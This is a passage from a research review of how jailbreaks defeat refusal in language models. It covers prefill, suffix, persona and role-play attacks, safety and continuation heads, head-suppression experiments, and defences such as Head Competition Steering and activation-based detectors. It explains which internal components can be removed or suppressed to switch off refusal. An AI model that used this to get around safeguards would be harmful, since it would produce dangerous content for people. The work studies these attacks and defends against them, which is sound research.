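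In these sets, 77 of the 110 features found in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 found in Gemma were inactive to begin with. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of successful requests fell to 372 on Llama (43%) and 103 on Gemma (12%), even though leaving the inactive ones in place should have made no difference. They concluded that removing the active features had switched on inactive ones, which then restored the refusal. Researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

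A control experiment showed that the choice of features mattered. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no jailbreaks on Llama and five on Gemma. When the researchers strengthened the backup features in Gemma during harmless requests, the model described meditation as harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss the topic.

The evidence from Llama is harder to interpret. After the removal, 74% of the backup features became active, about 97% of those at the marker that begins the text. A transformer processes this marker without access to the text after it, so activity there cannot depend on whether the request is harmful. The disturbance at that position may have activated the features. Many of them also seemed to relate to punctuation or programming syntax.

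Backup features could confound a test for response competition. If a model refuses after a researcher removes a component that pushes towards compliance, the removal might have activated refusal features that were inactive during the jailbreak. This is another reason to measure refusal both before and after the intervention.

### Refusal in reasoning models

Most of this work concerns models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, which becomes part of the context for its answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) tested how this reasoning affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, and steered it towards compliance while varying the reasoning.

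| Steering | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Towards compliance | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Towards compliance | None | 70% |
| Towards compliance | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering was less effective when the original reasoning, which came from runs that ended in refusal, stayed in the context. Reasoning written under steering led to compliance in almost half the cases, even after the steering had stopped. The written reasoning and the internal activity therefore both influence refusal, and they can push in opposite directions. This resembles competition between responses more closely than the single projection does, although the researchers created the disagreement themselves. They tested only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning mattered.

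In some reasoning models, the refusal signal drops abruptly without any steering. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the signal fell sharply just before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3-thinking, showed little or no drop. A sudden drop could mean that compliance overtook refusal or that the link from harm to refusal failed at the last step, and the probe's score alone cannot distinguish the two.

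### Can a model recognize harm without refusing?

Several studies from 2026 support the idea that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training mainly strengthened the feed-forward blocks' contribution to refusal rather than the recognition of harm. The last quarter of the network provided a median of 23% of that contribution before this training and 64% afterwards. Recognition thus seems to come largely from pretraining, and refusal from later changes near the end of the network.

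The connection between the two also appears narrow. In the open model OLMo, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depended on a small part of the information the model used for moral judgements. A probe might therefore detect that a model represents something as wrong even though that information never affects refusal. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap for unanswerable questions. In 11 models, the direction for recognizing such questions was almost perpendicular to the safety refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087.

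In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse, so recognizing harm can trigger refusal when the connection between the two works. But *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very strong recognition did not produce refusals without the attention heads that carry the refusal signal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) also distinguishes recognition from refusal at the level of individual heads.

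In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals under three kinds of attack. They found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families, and similar patterns in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The separation depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The researchers used layer 27 for the following comparison for successful attacks.

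| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Peak signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to adopt a persona | Active | Suppressed | Both active |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active | Both active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderately active |

The persona attack looks like a blocked link, and the code disguise looks like missed recognition followed by partial late recognition. The rewording attack does not fit any of the four accounts well, because the refusal signal was active before the reply although the harm signal was not, and the model still complied. Some other tendency may have outweighed the refusal, or the averages may combine different kinds of cases. The researchers measured the reply at the token where the signals peaked for each type of attack, so the comparison does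 not show when recognition began.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together. If a broken link between the directions were the problem, this training should help most when the model still represents the harm. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, while the success rate of the code disguise fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. But ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced the average to 15.7% and did slightly better against rewording (4.7% compared with 6.0%). The main advantage of linking the directions was that the model refused only 3.5% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show whether a broken link caused the original failures.

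Recognizing harm and refusing are separable enough that a jailbreak could block the link between them. A strong harm signal during a successful jailbreak is evidence against the model having missed the harm, but it doesn't rule out response competition. In the persona attack, the suppressed refusal signal was again a single projection, which gives only the net push towards refusing. The same low value could come from a weak push with little opposing it (2 − 1) or a strong push that another nearly cancelled (7 − 6).

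## Safety heads and continuation heads in two 7-billion-parameter models

To find out whether a weak refusal signal results from two opposing influences, researchers have to identify the components behind each. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tried this on a harmless task. Llama 2 chat models were told to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word, but were forbidden to use a particular word. If the statement is about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, forbidding "California" creates a conflict between the fact and the instruction, while forbidding "Florida" does not. On average, the odds of the correct answer were over 1,000 times lower when it was the forbidden word.

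To find the cause, the researchers split the final vector of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 contributions, one from each of the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks. They copied contributions from prompts with a conflict into matching prompts without one and measured how far the odds of the correct answer fell. The top 35 contributions, from 28 heads and seven feed-forward blocks, reproduced the whole drop. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models needed 36 and 34 contributions, respectively.

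These components worked in different ways. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, but another head in the top twelve gave it only 0.04%. Some heads also suppressed the wrong word. When the instructions mentioned California in passing and forbade an irrelevant word, the probability of the correct answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determined where even one of the heads attended. They found that the suppressing heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer, so these heads seem to respond to the model's predicted answer as well as to the instruction. If refusals are also spread across many varied components, removing two or three heads should have only a modest effect.

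### Path patching

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), Deng, Yang and colleagues looked for opposing heads during a prefill attack, a jailbreak in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Every prompt combined a harmful request with the same short phrase inviting the model to go on. In the clean version, the phrase was part of the user's message, and the models usually refused. In the jailbreak version, it came after the marker that ends the user's message, where the model's reply normally begins. This is a good comparison because the two versions differ only in the position of the phrase.

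The researchers located the important heads by path patching, which copies one component's activity from one run of the model into another while keeping the other components unchanged. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far a probability distribution Q departs from a reference distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)], summed over every token i

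The score of a head is the part of the jailbreak's effect that the patch undoes:

score = D(clean ‖ jailbreak) − D(clean ‖ patched)

In an invented example with two possible tokens, refusal has a probability of 0.9 after the clean prompt and 0.2 after the jailbreak, a divergence of about 1.15. If copying one head's clean activity into the jailbreak run raises the probability of refusal to 0.5, the divergence from the clean run falls to 0.37, and the head's score is the size of that drop, 0.78. A head scores zero if copying its activity doesn't change the probabilities.

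The paper describes copying in the opposite direction, from the jailbreak run into the clean one. A head that made no difference would then leave the clean distribution unchanged and receive the maximum score of 1.15. This description is probably a mistake, because only a few heads stood out and removing them later mattered. Over 100 prompts, the heads with the largest effects in Llama 2 7B were mostly in layers 15–17 and 25–27.

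A high score shows that a head matters to the next token, but not whether it pushes the model toward refusing or complying. Deng and colleagues therefore took the ten highest-scoring heads and set the output of each to zero during the attack. They called a head a safety head if this raised the attack success rate and a continuation head if it lowered the rate.

### Removing and amplifying the heads

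In the next experiments, the researchers either removed up to three heads of a single type or multiplied the output of those heads by five. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama 2 7B with three heads changed. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, and the other two datasets contain 100 each.

| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
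| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

The two types of head had opposite effects on all three datasets, while removing random heads changed little. According to Deng and colleagues, the attack succeeds because the model's tendency to continue text conflicts with its safety training. They report that amplifying the two types of head in Qwen2.5 7B also had opposite effects.

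The effects differ greatly in size, however. Amplifying continuation heads quadrupled the success rate on AdvBench, but removing them left success rates at 70% to 77% of what they had been. Removal is the better test of response competition because it measures what the heads contribute during the actual attack, while multiplying their output by five tests them at a strength they may never reach in ordinary use. Most of the successful attacks did not depend on these three heads. Continuation may involve many more components, as suppression did in the forbidden-word task, or other parts of the network may have compensated for the removal.

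By contrast, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that scaling the output of selected heads changed compliance only weakly and inconsistently. Fully removing those heads reduced harmful compliance much more and mostly preserved responses to harmless requests. The effect of amplifying a head is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

The safety heads also seemed to have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues used a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which the model had to answer "Yes" if a request was harmful. Llama 2 identified 89.0% of harmful requests normally, 51.5% without the safety heads and 96.2% with the heads amplified fivefold. It called at most 2.0% of harmless requests harmful, so the heads did not just make "Yes" more likely. In Qwen2.5, removing the heads left detection at 97.1%, but amplifying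 them fivefold reduced it to 44.6%, apparently because a stronger tendency to refuse led the model to answer "No". The researchers concluded that the safety heads mainly support recognizing harmful requests in Llama 2 and refusing them in Qwen2.5.

The amplification results therefore don't single out response competition. Strengthening the model's recognition of harm should also help if it had missed the harm, and a push towards refusal at the output fits all four accounts.

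### Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues turned the opposition into a defence called Head Competition Steering. At every token, the model runs three times on the same text: once normally, once with its safety heads amplified threefold and once with its continuation heads amplified threefold. The method then combines the three sets of token scores:

z = z(normal) + α [z(safety) − z(continuation)]

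The coefficient α sets how strong the intervention is. In an invented example with α = 2, a refusing token scores 2 in the normal run, 3 in the safety run and 1.5 in the continuation run. A complying token scores 3, 2.5 and 4 in the same runs. The combined scores are 2 + 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 5 for refusing and 3 + 2 × (2.5 − 4) = 0 for complying, so the model now refuses.

Running the model three times increases the compute needed for each token, so the researchers trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered outputs in a single run, a technique called distillation. The table includes these copies and a control that steered with random heads. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions precisely.

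| Model and method | JailbreakBench attacks | MaliciousInstruct attacks | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 26.0% | 58.0% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| Steered with random heads | 24.0% | 53.0% | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Steered with the chosen heads | 11.0% | 10.0% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| Distilled copy | 9.0% | 12.0% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unchanged | 36.0% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
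| Steered with random heads | 30.0% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Steered with the chosen heads | 9.0% | 7.0% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| Distilled copy | 8.0% | 5.0% | 74.1% | 71.9% |

The random-head control shows that the defence depends on which heads are steered. The defence's main side effect was a 10.9-point drop in Qwen2.5's instruction-following score. Steering random heads lowered the score by 7.4 points, so much of the drop seems to come from the steering procedure itself. Distillation removed nearly all of the drop.

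These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had also used the same two sets of attacks to classify the heads and choose α. Still, every value of α from 1 to 4 reduced the attacks' success rates. A larger limitation is that neither MMLU nor IFEval measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, where a constant push towards refusal would be most likely to do harm. Head Competition Steering has no conflict monitor, so it adds the same multiple of the difference at every token, whether or not refusal and compliance are competing.

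### Do opposite effects mean that both sides are active?

Deng and colleagues named the heads by their effect on the attack success rate, then used the same measure to confirm their roles. The confirmation has some value because amplifying a head does not necessarily have the opposite effect of removing it. But it does not show that a "continuation head" supports continuation. Removing any head needed for a coherent answer, such as one that tracks the topic, would also reduce harmful answers. A real continuation head should also affect how the model continues a harmless story.

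*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which found a sudden loss of refusal in some reasoning models, avoids part of this problem. It passed each head's output through a refusal probe individually and selected the heads that lowered the probe's score. It then tested those heads on a separate measure, the attack success rate, which fell below 10% when 3% of the heads were removed. The probe also revealed heads that pushed towards refusal at the same point, so opposing contributions occur together in these models. Showing that compliance had overtaken an active refusal would require the contributions towards refusal to stay strong while those against it grew.

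The evidence from Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 is narrow. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and a drive to continue text should matter most in a prefill attack. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter in role play, adversarial suffixes or attacks over several turns. *SafeSeek* raises the broader concern that existing methods for locating safety components rely on heuristic measures and generalize poorly.

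The researchers also cut off every reply after 32 tokens, reasoning that refusal and continuation usually become apparent early. But *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes replies that begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. A 32-token limit would count many of these as refusals.

The most serious difficulty is that the attack success rate cannot show whether safety heads and continuation heads are active on the same request. Removing safety heads can raise the rate only by turning refusals into harmful answers, and removing continuation heads can lower it only by doing the reverse. The two effects therefore come from different requests. Safety heads were active on some requests that the model refused despite the attack, and continuation heads were active on some that it answered. This could happen if the two kinds of head competed on every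 request, or if only one kind were active at a time.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second possibility. The researchers compared open questions about hazardous subjects with multiple-choice versions. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. When the researchers removed ten heads that promote the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a typical refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. They interpret this as direct evidence that choosing an answer competes with refusing.

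Yet their other measurements suggest that refusal was hardly active. With a tuned lens, which translates the activity at each layer into token probabilities, they found that the probability of the refusal opening stayed near zero at every layer in the multiple-choice format. The activity's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests and well below the 0.11 to 0.12 for open versions of questions the model usually refused. Choosing a letter may have kept refusal from forming. If so, removing the letter heads would create a weak refusal instead of uncovering a strong one.

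To demonstrate response competition, a researcher would have to measure the contributions of the safety heads and the continuation heads on the same request, at the same token, while the attack is succeeding, and compare them with a baseline from a similar harmless request. The researcher could then remove the continuation heads' contributions while holding every other component at the value it had during the attack. If the model then refused, the push towards refusal must have been present during the attack, because no other component could have become more active. Removing the safety heads' contributions as well should make the refusal disappear.

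### Weakening compliance in other experiments

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, removed a much larger part of Llama 2 7B. They attacked the model with an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that an algorithm optimizes to prevent refusal. They treated the model as a network of about 1.6 million connections between components and searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that could by itself reproduce the affirmative opening of a jailbroken reply. The circuit they removed contained about 80,000 connections, 5% of the total.

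They generated only the first token without the circuit, then let the intact model finish the reply. The model refused 48% of the requests in a set about hacking and theft and 80% in a more general set. The abstract describes this as reducing attack success by up to 80%. But inserting a random first token also produced refusals, on 28% and 30% of the requests respectively, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the start of the reply, which this kind of attack depends on.

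The remaining difference fits response competition, since weakening compliance brought back refusals. But the damaged model nearly always gave the same output, and it produced nonsense when allowed to write a whole reply. It might have begun its reply to a harmless request with the same refusing words, and Mehrbod and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect on other tasks. They also found that important components attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix, and took this as support for competing objectives. This is weak support because a model would need information from all parts of a prompt even if nothing in it conflicted.

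*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) used a better control for prefill attacks. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the attack reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then stopped the early tokens of the reply from attending to the attacker's words. Refusals rose to 24%, compared with 1% when the model lost the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The same intervention on the base model, which had no safety training, reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%.

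The supplied words thus affect the output mostly through ordinary text continuation, much as in the continuation-head account. This effect does not seem to depend on switching off a safety mechanism, since it works the same way in a model that has none. Kwon infers that refusal is largely a fallback that appears once the effect weakens. The safety-trained model shifted the freed probability to refusal words about eight times as strongly as the base model, but this could reflect either a refusal that was already active or a learned default.

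The result with a weaker prefill looks more like a contest. The model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and it tended to refuse those that a probe rated as more harmful. Depending on the layer, the probe rated a refused request as more harmful than an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The harm signal may therefore have more influence when the prefill is weaker, but 70 requests are too few to rule out differences in topic or severity as the explanation.

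Kwon also removed each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn, and no single removal reduced refusals of plain harmful requests. This doesn't contradict the existence of safety heads in the larger models. Refusal of a plain request may be strong enough to withstand the loss of any one head, while under attack a small loss can be enough to make the model comply.

### Refusal and affirmation under seven attacks

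*JailbreakScope*, which covers seven attack methods and five models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, comes closest to measuring both sides at once. It calculates how much each head's output directly raises the score of a refusing word such as "Sorry" relative to an affirmative one such as "Sure". It then selects the head that contributes most to refusal on harmful requests and the head that contributes most to affirmation on harmless ones. In Llama 2 7B, these are head 14 in layer 21 and head 4 in layer 26, respectively.

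These heads were named for their behaviour on plain requests, before any attack, unlike the safety and continuation heads. The table shows their average activity in Llama 2 7B. For the refusal head, 1 is its level on plain harmful requests, and for the affirmation head, 1 is its level on plain harmless ones. The last column is the product of the two values, modelled on the energy measure of conflict.

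| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Optimized suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewording by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Request encrypted as code | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Request nested in another task | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
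| Mutated jailbreak templates | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Prompt evolved by a genetic algorithm | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

For the optimized suffix and the rewording, each head was about as active as it ever is on plain requests, as response competition predicts. These averages probably don't come from a mix of prompts that each activated only one head, because an even mix would put both averages near 0.5. For one suffix prompt, affirmative and refusing words were both among the five most likely next words, and the affirmative ones pulled ahead in the last few layers. Chua and colleagues also found an active refusal signal before the reply under the same type of attack as the rewording, which fits the result here.

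With nested fictional scenes, there was hardly any refusal to overcome. Probes classified these prompts as safe at every layer of Llama 2 7B, so the model had probably failed to recognize the harm. *JailbreakScope* nevertheless concludes that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation. That doesn't fit the two attacks that left the refusal head at full strength. (The text gives the refusal head's activity for nested fiction as 0.9997, but its table has 0.0997, which matches the description of complete suppression.)

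For prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, the refusal head was fairly active and the affirmation head was not. In response to one of these prompts, the model began by refusing, but then the refusal head became less active and the model started to help. Measurements taken before the first word of the reply would miss whatever changed the outcome in a case like this.

In both models, prompts that a probe rated as safer also showed a larger shift from the refusal head to the affirmation head, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Much of the variation in refusal activity may therefore come from how harmful the model represents the request to be.

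These figures are a limited test of competition because they cover only one head on each side, and a head's direct contribution to a word does not show whether the reply depends on that head. For example, the likely next words after one reworded prompt were all refusing words, even though the affirmation head's average was high for that attack.

The results also vary between models. Under nested fiction, the refusal head's activity was 0.10 in Llama 2 7B but 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Even harmless requests activated the refusal head at 0.43 in Vicuna 7B and 0.56 in Llama 3 8B. Vicuna 7B's value of 0.65 for prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm is therefore much weaker evidence of an active refusal than the same value would be in Llama 2 7B.

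## Attacks that suppress early attention heads while the harm signal persists

*JailbreakScope* tracked heads that directly affect the first word of a reply, but an attack could also weaken refusal much earlier in the network. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal signal back through the lower layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They conclude that successful attacks suppress a small group of heads, mostly in the earliest layers, while other heads in the middle layers stay active. They interpret this to mean that the model still represents the harm, and that the attack bypasses its safety training without erasing it.

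The study needed pairs of prompts in which the model refused a plain harmful request but answered the same request under attack. The attacks included optimized suffixes, rewordings by another model and prompts filled with many example answers. About 10,000 attack samples gave only 378 usable pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, because most attacks failed. The averages may therefore mainly reflect the few methods that worked.

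### Tracing refusal back to individual heads

Yin and colleagues started from the refusal direction *r*, the difference in mean activity between harmful and harmless requests, in layer 14 of Llama 2 and layer 12 of Llama 3. Once an attention head has settled how much attention each token gets, it applies a fixed matrix *W* to the vectors it reads. This makes it possible to convert a direction in the head's output into a direction in its input:

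r · (Wx) = (Wᵀr) · x

Suppose a head turns the vector (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, x₁), and refusal lies along the first coordinate of the output. The head contributes 2x₂ to refusal, so the relevant direction in its input is (0, 2). The researchers repeated this step down to the lowest layer. At each layer, they added the results for all the heads to get the direction for the layer below. A head's score is how far its output at the end of the prompt extends along the direction traced for that head.

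The method ignores feed-forward blocks and the rescaling of vectors between layers. As written, it also follows only paths that pass through a head in every layer. In a transformer, whatever a head adds to the residual stream also travels directly to later layers, so a fuller trace would keep *r* itself at each step:

r(l − 1) = r(l) + Σ Wₕᵀ r(l), summed over the heads h in layer l

The published version has only the sum, so a positive score in an early layer may not mean that the head pushes towards refusal overall.

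To sort the heads, Yin and colleagues measured how much the distributions of their scores overlapped:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. Two bell curves of equal width overlap by 0.5 when their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. The researchers kept the heads whose scores for harmless and plain harmful requests overlapped by less than 0.5, then examined how an attack changed the scores.

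| Score under attack, compared with the plain harmful request | Llama 2 7B (480 heads examined) | Llama 3 8B (416 heads examined) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 43 | 80 |
| Clearly lower | 20 | 21 |
| Clearly higher | 19 | 17 |

More than 60% of the heads whose scores fall under attack are in layers 0–3, while most of those whose scores rise are in layers 5–12. Yin and colleagues call the second group "safety-aligned", but this name is an interpretation, since the only requirement for inclusion is that an attack raises the head's score.

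The numbers of rising and falling heads also stay close to each other when the threshold changes. At an overlap of 0.8, Llama 3 has 172 rising heads and 179 falling ones. An unusual prompt that shifted scores at random would raise about half the scores and lower the rest. But chance alone would not explain why the two groups sit in different layers, and the early group has a large effect on behavior.

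### Suppressing the early heads

Yin and colleagues suppressed the falling heads while the models processed plain harmful requests, which they normally refused. Compliance rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2. Suppressing the same number of random heads raised it to 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing eight of the falling heads was enough to reach 95.0% and 81.6%. In Llama 3 70B, suppressing eight heads made almost no difference, and it took about 40 to reach 97%.

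Refusal therefore depends heavily on a few heads, but it is less certain that real attacks succeed by suppressing them. Yin and colleagues found that weaker suppression had little effect, so they used a fixed, stronger setting instead of reproducing the activity seen during attacks. They accordingly describe suppression as sufficient for a jailbreak, but not as the only route. The reverse experiment, returning these heads to their normal activity during an attack, would be more informative. If this brought back the refusal, suppression of the heads would be part of the reason the attack had worked.

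The heads' location also makes the result hard to classify. Most of them act well before the middle layers, where the refusal direction takes shape, so suppressing them might prevent the model from representing the harm. Whether the attack causes missed recognition or blocks the link between recognition and refusal depends on what the remaining activity in the middle layers represents.

### What "persists" means

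The main evidence for persistence is the average absolute activity of heads in the middle layers along the refusal direction.

| Model | Plain harmful request | Under attack | Share remaining | Under attack, with the rising heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 56% | 0.181 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 72% | 0.0053 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 89% | 0.0034 |

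Taking absolute values counts a push away from refusal the same as a push towards it. Suppose four heads contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 on a plain request, and 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 under attack. The average absolute activity falls from 0.4 to 0.225, so 56% of it remains, as in Llama 2. But the net push towards refusal falls from 1.6 to 0.1, so only 6% of it remains.

This possibility is realistic because Yin and colleagues found that attacks made some heads strongly positive and others strongly negative. This pattern might even reflect competition inside the network, but the averages don't separate the positive heads from the negative ones. They also lack a baseline from harmless requests, so 56% of the original level could be close to what any prompt produces.

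Suppressing the rising heads reduced the activity that remained under attack by only 14% to 18%, so most of it came from elsewhere or survived through other paths.

It is also unclear whether these heads respond to harm. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the researchers could divide its score exactly among the tokens it attends to. Under attack, the words of the harmful request contributed little to the scores of either group, with medians within about 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The attacker's added text contributed about −1.5 to the scores of the falling heads and +1.5 to those of the rising ones. The rising heads may therefore respond mainly to features of the attack, such as an elaborate fictional setting.

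Another possible explanation is that the attacker's words can carry traces of a request that came before them, because attention has already moved information between tokens by the middle layers. Putting the same text around a harmless request would help separate the effect of the attack text from that of the request. If the heads were just as active, their activity would be a sign of the attack's style rather than of harm.

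### A detector without a trained classifier

Yin and colleagues then used this internal activity to detect harmful prompts. For each component of the model, they measured the output along the refusal direction and expressed it in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests. They averaged the *m* highest scores and flagged the prompt if the result exceeded a threshold. The method doesn't require training a classifier, but it needs labelled examples to derive the refusal direction and choose the threshold.

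The researchers evaluated it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They averaged the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, then averaged the results across ten test sets, weighted by size. The table compares the detector with the models' own refusals and with two classifiers trained for the task. The last three columns show results on the test sets that contain attacks.

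| Method | All ten sets | HarmBench attacks | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, own refusals | 0.664 | 0.832 | 0.581 | 0.885 |
| Llama 2 7B, detector | 0.752 | 0.797 | 0.649 | 0.880 |
| Llama 3 8B, own refusals | 0.797 | 0.864 | 0.887 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3 8B, detector | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.943 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.877 | 0.836 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| WildGuard | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

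The Llama 3 detector had the highest overall score, but WildGuard did better on all three attack sets. The detector's small lead comes mainly from a large collection of ordinary user conversations, on which it scored 0.804 and WildGuard scored 0.707. Llama Guard 3 and 4 scored only 0.599 and 0.666 overall.

In Llama 2, where less of the activity remained under attack, the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the attack sets. The improvement was much larger in models that often failed to refuse. On SALAD-Bench, for example, the score for Gemma 2B rose from 0.270 to 0.976. These models must contain information about harmful prompts that their refusals don't use, as expected if the link is blocked.

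But the detector does not test whether the net push towards refusal remains. Because it keeps the highest scores for each prompt, it can leave out components that push the other way. For Gemma 27B, it averaged the scores of only 38 of 952 candidates, so a strong split between positive and negative components could trigger it. This is less of a concern for Llama 3 8B, where it averaged 875 of 1,055. On a test set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, the Llama 3 detector still flagged about 58%, while the model itself refused 67%.

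*False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests that probes for such signals may learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. It reports that a probe on Gemma 3 4B correctly classified 99.6% of prompts similar to its training data, but only 29.5% and 34.2% of those in two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. The detector's results across ten test sets make surface patterns less likely to be the whole explanation for its success, but prompts in safety benchmarks can share a style as well as harmful content.

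### Competition or a blocked link in role play

A study of role-play attacks includes the control that the evidence on persistent activity needs. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammar and output format. They placed both in the same role-play prompt and subtracted the average activity for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. To measure how much of this difference survived, they compared it with the difference for the plain requests:

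retention = (d · r) / (r · r)

Here *d* is the difference inside the role play, and *r* is the difference without it. A value near one means the difference is about as strong in its original direction as it was without the role play. When an attack succeeded, the difference remained strong at the request but became weaker at the markers where the reply begins. At those markers, it was also weaker when the role play overcame a refusal than when the model still refused.

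This comparison can help distinguish a blocked link from response competition. The numbers in the invented example below are projections onto the refusal direction, measured where the reply begins.

| Situation | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Role play adds a push of 5 away from refusal | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| Role play blocks most of the harm signal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

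A projection of 1 for the harmful request fits either explanation. But if the role play only added a constant push towards compliance, it would affect both requests equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues found a smaller difference, which favours a blocked link. Competition could still shrink the difference if the push towards compliance were stronger for harmful requests, or if a large push made later layers respond less to everything else.

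Reversing selected changes in activity at the start of the reply restored refusals. This confirms that activity there influences the outcome, but not that a blocked link was the cause. The researchers also tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present, so even a single role-play attack may not have one separable cause.

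The pattern matches the persona attack that Chua and colleagues studied. But their code disguise also suppressed the harm signal, so we can't assume that a blocked link in role play explains other jailbreaks.

### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) make the strongest case for a shared mechanism, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well enough, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in the model's activity when they added the jailbreak to a request. Vectors from different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models easiest to jailbreak.

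The researchers then subtracted each vector from the models' activity during attacks that had succeeded, including attacks of other types. They repeated this after removing the part of each vector that lay along a harmfulness direction. The table shows the average attack success rates after steering, compared with 100% before.

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector subtracted |
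|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
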